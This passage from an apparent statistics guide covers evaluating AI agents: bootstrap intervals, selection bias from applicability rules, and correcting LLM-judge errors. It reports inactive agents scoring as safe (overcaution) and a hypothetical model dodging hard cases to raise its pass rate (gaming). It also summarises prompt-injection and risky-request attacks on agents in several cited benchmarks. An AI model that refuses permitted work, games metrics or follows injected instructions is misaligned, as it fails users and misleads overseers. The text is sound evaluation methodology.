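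Grouping sometimes narrows an interval instead of widening it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested medical agents' access to the records of 100 patients, using the same full set of conditions for every patient. The patients' averages were so similar that some of the main rates had design effects between 0.28 and 0.88, making their intervals narrower than those for independent trials. These intervals reflect only the choice of patients, so they don't cover results under other conditions.

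### Resampling whole scenarios

The design effect formula is hard to apply when some scenarios have five applicable runs and others have one. The number of applicable runs also depends partly on chance, so repeating all 200 runs might give 100 or 120 applicable runs instead of 110. If the runs are independent, the Wilson interval can treat the 110 as fixed. But if bills come up more often in easy scenarios than in hard ones, the number of applicable runs and the pass rate rise and fall together.

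The bootstrap deals with both problems. The evaluators draw scenarios at random from the ones they have, putting each back after drawing it, until they have drawn as many as they started with. Some scenarios appear two or three times and others not at all. Each time they draw a scenario, they include all its runs. They then calculate the pass rate for the drawn scenarios, repeat the procedure a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

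They must recount both the passes and the applicable runs at every draw. Here is a small example with four scenarios and five runs of each:

| Scenario | Applicable runs | Passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The pass rate is 7/10, or 70%. If the evaluators draw A, A, B and D, they have 12 passes in 14 applicable runs, or 85.7%. If they kept the original denominator of 10, they would get 12/10, or 120%. If they draw B, C, C and D, they have 2 passes in 6 applicable runs, or 33.3%.

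*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach where the number of checks varies from patient to patient. The researchers tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. A check on a particular treatment or test result applies only if the patient's record supports it. The researchers resampled whole patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's stages of care and applicable checks. They calculated failure rates by dividing total failures by total applicable checks.

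GPT-5.1 left out something required in 5.2% of the 10,595 checks on its decisions, its use of evidence and its assessment of the patient's condition. Resampling patients gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 5.9%. This is roughly one and a half times as wide as the interval would be if the checks were independent, which is about 4.8% to 5.7%.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of decisions in obstetrics and gynecology, uses a formula whose denominator is the total number of cases in each draw. A draw can also contain no applicable runs, as when the evaluators in the small example pick scenario D four times. *MisleadQA* (2026), which gives models misleading information along with questions, treats a rate as undefined instead of zero when its denominator is zero. A rate of zero would wrongly imply that the model failed every applicable run in the draw.

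Model A's evaluators can include the undecided runs by calculating both worst-case bounds in every draw, then taking the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds.

Bootstrap intervals are less reliable with few scenarios. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work in several stages, checked its own intervals by simulation. A 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value only 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of cases, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. Drawing more bootstrap samples from the same 12 cases would not help, because it adds no new cases.

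The bootstrap also doesn't work for a perfect record. If Model A never gave away the bank details, every draw contains zero failures and the interval has no width. *DMAIC-Bench* had this problem with a result of 20 correct out of 20, and gives the exact lower limit of 86% instead, though that limit ignores any grouping. Grouping could matter a great deal for Model A. If the 9 runs with a stranger's request came from only two scenarios, and repeated runs always had the same result, there would be only two independent observations, and the failure rate could be as high as 78%.

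## Can two models be compared when different scenarios apply to each?

The company is also considering Model B for the same job, so the evaluators run it through the same scenarios. To make the results easy to match, suppose now that there are 200 different scenarios and each model attempts each one once. Model A's results are the same as before. For Model B, a bill falls due in 160 runs, of which it passes 120 and fails 40. The other 40 runs are N/A, and none are undecided.

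| Counting rule | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Passes over all runs | 78/200 = 39.0% | 120/200 = 60.0% | B |
| Passes over applicable runs | 78/110 = 70.9% | 120/160 = 75.0% | B |
| Decided-only pass rate | 78/102 = 76.5% | 120/160 = 75.0% | A |
| N/A runs count as passes | 168/200 = 84.0% | 160/200 = 80.0% | A |

Reading Model A's 8 undecided runs could settle part of the disagreement, since A would overtake B on applicable runs if 5 of them were passes. But it would not solve the bigger problem, which is that the 110 runs behind A's rate and the 160 behind B's come from different sets of scenarios, and the models' own behavior helped determine those sets.

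### How behavior changes which scenarios count

Suppose some of the invoices contain an obvious mistake. Model A queries these with the supplier as soon as they arrive, and the supplier usually withdraws them, so no bill falls due and the approval check doesn't apply. Model B doesn't query them, so the bills fall due and B has to decide whether to ask the manager before paying. It usually asks, because the mistake is easy to see.

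Model B therefore passes in scenarios where A had already dealt with the problem. A's behavior is arguably better, but it lowers A's pass rate among applicable runs, because the bills that still fall due are the ones where nothing looks wrong and approval is easier to forget. A model can also raise its pass rate by avoiding hard cases. If A handed every difficult supplier to a colleague, only the easy bills would be left.

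This is a form of selection bias. Both models face the same 200 scenarios, but the comparison becomes unfair when the evaluators keep only the runs that reached a certain point, because the models affect which runs get there. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure patients' quality of life a year into a drug trial. If the drug keeps some very ill people alive, the survivors who took it will be sicker on average than the survivors who didn't, so the drug can look harmful even if it harmed nobody.

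A good applicability rule doesn't prevent this. A rule based on the company's accounts rather than the verdict can correctly show that no bill fell due, but not whether that was because of the scenario or the model.

### The scenarios that applied to both

The evaluators can sort the 200 scenarios by which model the check applied to:

| The check applied to | Scenarios | Passes by A | Passes by B |
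|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both models | 100 | 74 (74%) | 72 (72%) |
| Model A only | 10 | 4 (40%) | N/A |
| Model B only | 60 | N/A | 48 (80%) |
| Neither model | 30 | N/A | N/A |

On the 100 scenarios that applied to both models, A is slightly ahead, passing 74% to B's 72%. Across all applicable runs, B leads 75.0% to 70.9%. That lead comes entirely from the scenarios that applied to only one model. The 60 extra scenarios for B raise its pass rate, and the 10 extra ones for A lower its pass rate.

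These comparisons suit different decisions. If a company lets the assistant handle invoices from the day they arrive, the assistant's own habits determine which bills fall due, so 70.9% and 75.0% are the pass rates the manager would see when a bill is due. The accountant cares more about the 84.0% and 80.0%, which mean that 32 of A's 200 runs and 40 of B's had a bill to pay but no confirmed pass.

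The 74% and 72% are the best evidence of how the two models behave in the same situation. But they leave out 60 of B's 160 applicable runs and don't show what A would do with an obviously faulty invoice that fell due anyway. The 100 scenarios are also not a neutral sample of the company's work, because both models' behavior affected which scenarios were included, and few of them contain invoices that a query would have removed.

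### When an intervention changes the denominator

The same problem arises when researchers compare a model with an altered version of itself. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) studies whether models follow a prompt that contradicts what they have memorized. The test first finds facts that the model can recall without help, then gives the model a false statement about each fact and checks whether its answer matches the statement or the memorized fact.

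The usual measure is the update rate, the share of answers that follow the prompt among those that follow either the prompt or memory. It excludes answers that don't clearly follow one or the other, much as N/A runs are excluded. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity as it answered, to try to make it rely less on the prompt, and compared the results with those of random alterations of the same size. In one model, 41% of answers were unclear after the targeted alteration and 27% after the random one, so the two update rates covered different sets of questions.

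Excluding unclear answers from the update rate can hide a change in how often a model follows the prompt. Suppose that out of 100 known facts, a model follows the prompt on 60, follows its memory on 20 and gives an unclear answer on 20. Its update rate is 60/80, or 75%. After an alteration, the counts are 45, 15 and 40. The update rate is still 75% (45/60), although the model follows the prompt on 15 fewer questions.

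Gupta and Gupta corrected for this by dividing by all the facts in a set they had fixed before the alteration. One estimated effect changed from a drop of 4.0 percentage points to a drop of 16.2. They recommend using a fixed denominator as standard practice for such experiments.

The larger figure measures something slightly different, because a rate with a fixed denominator also falls when an alteration garbles the answers. A drop may mean that the model relies less on the prompt or that it no longer answers clearly, so the researchers also report the share of unclear answers.

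### Agents that look safe because they do little

A version of this problem favors the less capable model in safety tests, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones, therefore divides safety-critical moments into safe actions, unsafe actions and moments without a useful action. An agent with 50 safe actions, 10 unsafe actions and 40 moments without a useful action avoids unsafe actions 90% of the time but acts safely only 50% of the time. When it does act, 83.3% of its actions are safe. That last figure is also open to selection, since an agent that acted in only five moments, all safely, would score 100%.

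*BARC-Bench* (2026) counts stopping to ask the user separately from completing the task safely. Its main safety measure is the share of tasks in which none of five attempts contains a violation. An agent that always stopped to ask would score 100%, so the measure is informative only alongside the rate of completed tasks.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether inactivity inflated their results. They tested models that control simulated robots, and counted a run as safe if it broke none of the rules for that task, such as a limit on contact force. They then looked for runs in which the robot failed its task, broke no rule and touched nothing. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of model and task set, and at most 7.2% in the others. Counting only runs with some contact changed the safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points.

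This is good evidence that inactivity doesn't explain the general level of safety. Failed runs broke a rule 58% of the time, compared with 22% for successful runs. But 3.8 points can still affect a close ranking. Five of the models attempted the same kitchen tasks from the same starting positions, and their safety rates ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 had the highest rate, but it made no contact in 7.2% of its runs. Excluding those runs would lower its rate to about 48%, below the other four models' uncorrected rates. Contact is also a weak test of activity, because a robot that brushes against a cupboard and stops has had little chance to spill a drink.

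#### The Safe Agency Score

Another approach is to test harmless work as well. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, put agents in a simulated office where a user makes a series of ordinary requests and then a risky one, such as removing the human approval step from a company's release process. The attack success rate is the share of risky cases in which the agent makes the unsafe change. The researchers combine it with the agent's record on harmless requests in a Safe Agency Score:

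Safe Agency Score = success rate on harmless requests × (rate of harmless changes − rate of unsafe changes)

If the difference in parentheses is negative, it counts as zero. GPT-5.3 Codex changed files in 91.9% of harmless cases and made the unsafe change in 23.1% of risky ones, a difference of 68.8 points. Multiplying this difference by the model's success rate on harmless requests gives 68.5%.

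| System | Attack success rate | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, run in OpenAI's Codex software | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 0.0% |

The third row is the clearest case of a system that looks safe because it does little. With the Codex software, the model almost never made the unsafe change, but it rarely made the harmless ones either. This shows up in the score, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scores nearly the same for the opposite fault, making almost any change on request. Anyone choosing between systems therefore needs the separate rates as well as the score.

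The comparison between the top two rows depends on how undecided cases are counted. In 35 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 156 risky cases and 12 of GPT-5.3 Codex's, the agent had changed the file but the scoring could not establish whether the result was unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues count these as unsuccessful attacks, which gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a slightly lower attack rate. If they were all successful, the rates would be 42.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

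#### Attacks among completed tasks

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) hides malicious material in "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that agents load to help with a task, while the user's own request is harmless. It reports how often the attack succeeds across all cases, and separately how often it succeeds in only those cases where the agent fully completes the task.

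| Model, run in the Codex software | Attack success in all cases | Attack success in completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 23/66 = 34.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 12/27 = 44.4% |

MiniMax-M2.7 looks safer over all cases and less safe over completed ones. This reversal does not show that its lower overall rate comes only from completing fewer tasks. The 95% Wilson intervals for the completed tasks are about 24% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and 28% to 63% for MiniMax-M2.7, so chance could easily explain the reversal. The two models also completed different numbers of tasks, and the 27 that MiniMax-M2.7 completed may well have been the easier ones.

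Completion can depend on the attack too. In a subset of 60 cases, GPT-5.4 in the Codex software completed 50.0% of the original tasks but only 31.7% of the versions containing an attack. Some runs therefore drop out of the denominator because of the attack itself. The rate among completed tasks still shows how often a user who receives finished work has also been the victim of an attack. But it has the same weakness as the comparison between 70.9% and 75.0% when used to decide which model resists attacks better.

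### Remedies and what they cost

#### Make the situation arise

The evaluators could start every run on the day a bill falls due, with the same correspondence already in the inbox. The check would then apply to all 200 runs of both models. Bisconti and colleagues come close to this by having a scripted user make the risky request at a set point. This gave them 156 scored cases for eight of their nine models and 155 for the ninth.

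The test is less realistic than an ordinary run because somebody has to write the earlier correspondence. If that correspondence shows an assistant ignoring an obvious mistake for two weeks, Model A has to continue work that it would have done differently. The test would also miss A's useful habit of querying faulty invoices. It would measure how often each model asks for approval once a bill is due, but the evaluators would need ordinary runs to find out how often each model reaches that point.

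#### Fix the set of scenarios

Alternatively, the evaluators can decide which scenarios count and keep the same denominator for every model. If they base the list on one model's results, however, they favor that model. Here a run counts as a pass only if a bill fell due and the model got approval:

| Scenarios in the denominator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 110 that applied to A | 78/110 = 70.9% | 72/110 = 65.5% |
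| The 160 that applied to B | 74/160 = 46.3% | 120/160 = 75.0% |
| The 170 that applied to either | 78/170 = 45.9% | 120/170 = 70.6% |

Each model wins easily on its own list, because the other model is penalized for its N/A runs. Using all 170 scenarios doesn't solve this, since A still loses credit for every invoice it got the supplier to withdraw.

Basing the set on one model made more sense for Gupta and Gupta, who compared several trained versions of the same starting model. In their main test, they gave every trained version of the smallest starting model the same 1,089 facts, which that model had known before the training. The update rate still left out each version's unclear answers, so its denominator could vary. For unrelated models, deriving the set from the tasks is better. Fan and colleagues select the safety limits for each task using the same rules for every robot model. For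 example, the limit on tilting a held object doesn't apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

Such rules can be too coarse. If a task has two parts and one of them requires tilting, Fan and colleagues drop the limit for the whole run and may miss a spill in the other part. If a task is meant to create a situation but a model's behavior prevents it, the evaluators still have to decide how to count the run.

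#### Compare matched scenarios

A paired comparison uses only scenarios that applied to both models and compares their results on each one, so both models face the same mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose that in 100 shared scenarios, both models pass 60, only A passes 14, only B passes 12 and neither passes 14. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 26 scenarios where the models differ. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to pass any one of these, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 12 would occur about 85% of the time. A's lead of two scenarios is therefore no evidence that it is better. A would have to pass at least 19 of the 26 for the result to reach the usual 5% threshold.

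Gupta and Gupta use this test, and when their models have learned different facts, they restrict it to the facts both models have learned. They also report how many facts remain each time, which matters because the shared set can become small. Each model the evaluators add can shrink it further. If they also tested a Model C and a bill came due for it in only 50 of the 100 shared scenarios, a comparison of all three models would use those 50, and the ranking of A and B could reverse even though neither had behaved differently.

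#### Report two rates side by side

The easiest remedy is to report the applicability rate next to the pass rate among applicable runs. For Model A, 55% of runs were applicable and 70.9% of those passed. For Model B, the figures were 80% and 75.0%. Readers can then see that the pass rates may not be comparable, but not which model is better.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) report results in a similar way in *AgentS4D*. They ran 20 combinations of model and agent software on the same 328 cases, most of which place malicious instructions somewhere the agent might look, such as a file or a web page. The attack succeeded in 68.00% of all 6,560 runs. The rate rises to 75.75% after excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered the instructions or defended against them. Based on the published rates, this removes about 670 runs, about 540 of which were safe.

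Poor logging can raise the apparent attack rate under the second measure, but not the first. The second measure always keeps unsafe runs in the denominator, but includes safe runs only when there is evidence of exposure or defense. If the logs fail to record that an agent opened a file, only safe runs can drop out. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by publishing both rates and by not describing the unconfirmed runs as successful defenses.

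For Models A and B, the most useful next step is to combine two of these remedies. The evaluators can keep the paired result for the 100 shared scenarios and make the bill fall due for Model A in the 60 scenarios that applied only to B. Model A passed 74 of the shared scenarios, so it would need to pass 46 of the other 60 to match Model B's 120 out of 160.

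## How do the judge's errors change the pass rate, and can they be corrected?

The bounds and intervals calculated so far for Model A assume that every recorded pass and fail is correct. If the judge tends to pass bad runs, they would all be too high, and doing more runs would not fix this. If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, the evaluators can estimate how often it passes bad runs and fails good ones, then adjust the pass rate.

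Suppose they do extra runs of Model A until the judge has decided 100 more, and people then read those records without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans pass | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Humans fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true passes that the judge passes, here 57/60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of true fails that the judge fails, here 28/40, or 70%. "True" means whatever the human readers decided, so their mistakes affect both figures. This judge rarely rejects a run in which Model A properly asked for approval, but it passes 30% of the runs in which the model didn't.

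### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Let θ be the true pass rate among the runs the judge decided. The judge's passes are a mixture of true passes that it recognized and true fails that it let through:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test gives a misleading count of how many people are ill.

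In the original 200 runs, the judge passed 30 of the 42 it decided, or 71.4%. The corrected rate is (0.714 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 63.7%, which is about 27 true passes instead of 30. When the code's 48 passes are included, the correction lowers the decided-only pass rate from 76.5% to 73.3%. The correction applies only to the judge's 42 runs. Applying it to all 102 decided runs would assume that the code makes the same mistakes as the judge, and would give 71.5%.

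A lenient judge doesn't always inflate the pass rate. If more than 85.7% of the runs were true passes, this judge would wrongly fail more runs than it wrongly passed, so the correction would raise the rate.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and 0.65 here. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the other figures, and a small J can make the result useless.

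### Which runs people should label

Code scores the clearest runs before the judge sees any, so a judge's accuracy on all runs usually overstates its accuracy on the runs it has to score. Suppose the evaluators had tested Model A's judge on easier runs and found a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected pass rate would then be 69.8% instead of 63.7%, and it would still include most of the inflation caused by the judge's leniency.

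*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a two-stage evaluation, had this problem. It tests whether agents doing security work stay within the limits a client has set. Code confirmed violations in 227 of 1,440 runs. A judge read the other 1,213 and flagged 331 of them (27.3%).

On 100 earlier records that five people had labelled, the same judge cleared only 17 of the 26 runs that had no violation, or 65.4%. That figure can't be right for the new runs. A judge that wrongly flags 34.6% of clean runs, and flags violations even more often, should flag at least 34.6% of any large set. It flagged only 27.3% of the new runs, so a correction using the earlier figure would give a negative number of violations. Part of the mismatch may be chance, since the earlier records included only 26 clean runs. They also included many borderline cases. In eight of the nine clean runs that the judge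 flagged, one or two of the five people had seen a violation too.

An expert therefore labelled 100 runs that had actually reached the judge, half of them flagged and half cleared. Of the 50 flagged runs, 36 were real violations. All 50 cleared runs were clean. It would be wrong to conclude that the judge clears 50 of 64 clean runs, or 78.1%, because the sample contains a much larger share of flagged runs than the evaluation did. Weighting the two halves by their real shares gives:

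72.7% / (72.7% + 27.3% × 14/50) = 90.5%

With this figure, the estimated share of Claude Opus 4.8's runs without a violation rises from 70.0% to 77.4%. The correction also assumes that the judge missed no violations. A check of 50 cleared runs found none, but that result is compatible with violations in up to 5.8% of the 882 runs the judge cleared, or about 50 runs.

Error rates measured on one set of runs can also be wrong for a new set, even if the judge hasn't changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes judges whose accuracy depends on the kind of record they read. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures in short records and 50% in long ones. If half of the labelled failures come from short records, the judge's specificity on the labelled set is 70%. For an agent whose failures are nearly all in long records, its specificity is close to 50%.

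Taking a majority vote over several readings doesn't reliably solve this. If the readings are independent and each catches a given failure 90% of the time, a majority of three catches it 97% of the time. But if each reading catches the failure only 40% of the time, the majority catches it 35% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct, so the error in the corrected rate can grow or shrink.

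### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the evaluation and the human labels. If the judge decided n runs and passed a share p of them, and people labelled m₁ true passes and m₀ true fails, the variance is approximately:

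[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the uncertainty from having a limited number of runs. The other two are the uncertainty from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. The full method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

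For Model A's 42 judged runs and 100 labels, the corrected interval is about 37% to 84%. An ordinary Wilson interval around the uncorrected 71.4% is 56% to 83%, which is narrower only because it ignores the judge's errors. Even with unlimited runs, 100 labels would leave about 10 percentage points of uncertainty on either side.

#### Dividing the labels between passes and fails

If the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when:

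m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For Model A this is 0.4 × √6, or 0.98, so the evaluators should aim for about as many true fails as true passes. However, they don't know which runs are true fails until somebody has read them. They can select extra runs that the judge failed, but then they have to reweight the results, as Caldwell and colleagues did.

#### Is the judge worth using?

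Lee and colleagues also ask when it would be better to use the human labels alone. They assume judging is cheap enough that the number of judged runs is practically unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. If both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

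By this test, Model A's judge never beats direct human labelling if the labelled runs are a random sample, whatever the true pass rate. The judge also decided only 42 runs, so people could label all of them with less than half the work of labelling 100 others. The correction is more useful for an evaluation with thousands of judged runs.

#### How well the method worked

In simulations of a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the few true rates where false passes and false fails cancel out.

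Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They used 10% of the votes to measure each judge's errors and the rest to check the results. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone on this task, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

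The correction had mixed effects on rankings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected scores ranked all six models correctly in none of 100 trials, and the corrected scores did so in 37. But with GPT-4.1, the uncorrected scores were right in 86 trials and the corrected ones in only 46. GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already good, so the correction mostly added noise from the small set of labels. When 40% of the votes went to measuring the judge's errors, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%.

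### How shared labels can produce a false winner

The correction is most useful if evaluators can measure a judge's errors once and reuse the results for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the models have very different pass rates, provided the judge's error rates on true passes and on true fails are each the same for every model. They acknowledge that differences in the length or style of responses could make these error rates vary between models.

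Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it fails. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key was used to determine whether it actually did.

In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

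| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction using Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction using each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ using each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared labels, the correction puts the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, and the 95% intervals in parentheses make this result look certain. Both judges accepted over 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. This difference could not be detected from Qwen's labels, so the correction treated Gemma's lower score as real and widened the gap between the models.

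When two models share one set of error rates, the corrected difference between their pass rates is the observed difference divided by J, because the rest of the formula cancels out. The correction can widen the gap between the models but can't reverse it. The improved rankings in Lee and colleagues' experiment must therefore have come from measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

The same thing could happen with Models A and B. Suppose the judge decided 60 of Model B's runs and passed 45, or 75%, compared with 71.4% for Model A. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the corrected pass rates are 69.2% for B and 63.7% for A, so B's lead grows from 3.6 points to 5.5. But if B writes smoother messages and the judge passes 40% of B's failed runs instead of 30%, B's corrected rate is 63.6% and the lead disappears.

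PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels differently. It starts with the human pass rate in the labelled runs and adjusts it according to whether the judge was more or less generous on the rest:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

For Model A, λ = 1 would give 60% + (71.4% − 69%), or 62.4%. The method uses a smaller λ when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels and doesn't become very unstable. In Fiedler's biology test, the method identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead.

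Lee and colleagues' simulations show that PPI++ is biased if the labelled runs have a different true pass rate from the rest, as they would if evaluators chose equal numbers of passes and fails. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle that difference, but not a judge whose error rates vary between models. PPI++ with a random sample of labelled runs from each model is better for comparing models, because evaluators can control which runs they label but have little control over how a model's style affects the judge's verdicts.

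Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning that a shared correction may mislead, but the correction can also mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost exactly tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. The intervals for both leads excluded zero.

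In this unusual setup, the judges were asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key recorded only whether the final answer was right. A judge that failed a lucky guess because of its bad reasoning would therefore be marked wrong. This could explain some of the low J values, but the formula would amplify a difference between models whatever caused those values.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found the same problem in coding agents, using software tests as the reference. For 20 pairs of agent versions, reusing the older version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The size of the increase is uncertain because, in about a quarter of the bootstrap samples, J was zero or negative for at least one pair, which left the correction undefined. The judges also accepted more failed patches from the stronger agents,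 perhaps because a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct work. If this pattern is common, a correction based on an old model will tend to overstate its successor's pass rate.

### Agreement figures and what they hide

Many papers summarize a judge's accuracy with an agreement coefficient instead of sensitivity and specificity. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers rarely explained how ties, unreadable replies or abstentions were handled.

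They also show that five popular coefficients are the same number when every verdict is a pass or a fail: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's, for example, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. With only two possible verdicts there are only two ranks, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers and leaves the correlation unchanged. For the 100 labelled runs of Model A, all five are:

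(57 × 28 − 3 × 12) / √(60 × 40 × 69 × 31) = 0.69

When verdicts are yes-or-no, the different correlation measures are equal, so reporting several of them creates a false impression of independent evidence. It isn't clear how often this happens, because only three of the 24 papers mainly used yes-or-no verdicts. Eleven used graded scores, for which the measures do differ.

Cohen's kappa does add some information. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance from the two pass rates:

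kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the humans agree on 85 of the 100 runs. If the humans passed 60% of runs and the judge 69%, each at random, they would agree 53.8% of the time, so kappa is 0.68. Kappa is slightly below the correlation between their verdicts (0.69) because the judge passes more runs than the humans do. The two coefficients are equal only when both pass the same share of runs.

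Accuracy, kappa and the other coefficients don't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. They would stay the same if the errors were reversed, with 12 good runs rejected and 3 bad ones accepted. But sensitivity would then be 82.6% and specificity 90.3%, and the correction would raise Model A's judged pass rate to 84.7% instead of lowering it to 63.7%. Evaluators should publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate all these measures.

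#### When the judge may abstain

Validation becomes harder when people and judges can also answer that they can't decide. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items:

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: can't assess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Humans: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Humans: can't assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to score it:

| Treatment of "can't assess" | Items | Accuracy | Kappa | What it measures |
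|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Exclude the item if either side abstains | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 | Agreement when both sides commit themselves |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 | Agreement on which items clearly meet the criterion |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 | Agreement on the verdict and on when to abstain |

All three are legitimate, but they measure different things, as do the counting rules for pass rates. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend stating which one was used and reporting how often the judge abstains. Excluding abstentions makes a judge look better if it avoids the hard cases, and counting them as "unmet" hides which cases it marked as having insufficient evidence.

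The abstention rate can be informative in itself. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gives judges samples altered to provoke biased scores. In one experiment, judges could answer "N/A", and some did so on more than half of the samples in one category. The benchmark leaves abstentions out of the scores and reports their rate separately.

For Model A, sensitivity and specificity describe only the runs that the judge decided, so they can't show how many of the 8 undecided runs passed. Correcting the verdicts on the other runs moves the worst-case bounds on the pass rate from 70.9%–78.2% to 68.0%–75.2%.

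### The code can be wrong too

The correction so far assumes that all 60 of the code's verdicts are right. Suppose a person reads the code's 12 fails and finds that in 2 of them Model A had requested approval through a tool that the code doesn't check. Changing those 2 verdicts to passes raises the code's passes from 48 to 50 and the corrected decided-only rate from 73.3% to 75.3%, which cancels most of the correction for the judge's errors.

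*PRODUCTWEBBENCH* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can change a website without breaking the rest of it. Code decides whether they succeeded, and the researchers checked that code by giving a language model judge the evidence from 600 sampled runs. They excluded 45 runs because the judge's reply was unreadable, and reported doing so. On the other 555, the judge and the code agreed 97.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

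The code failed 521 of the 555 runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with it 93.9% of the time, which makes the 97.7% agreement less impressive. The judge accepted all 34 of the code's passes but would also have passed 13 runs that the code failed. The agreement rate doesn't show which was right about those 13. If the judge was right, the code had rejected 13 of 47 successful runs, or more than a quarter. If the judge was too lenient, the code may have been right every time.

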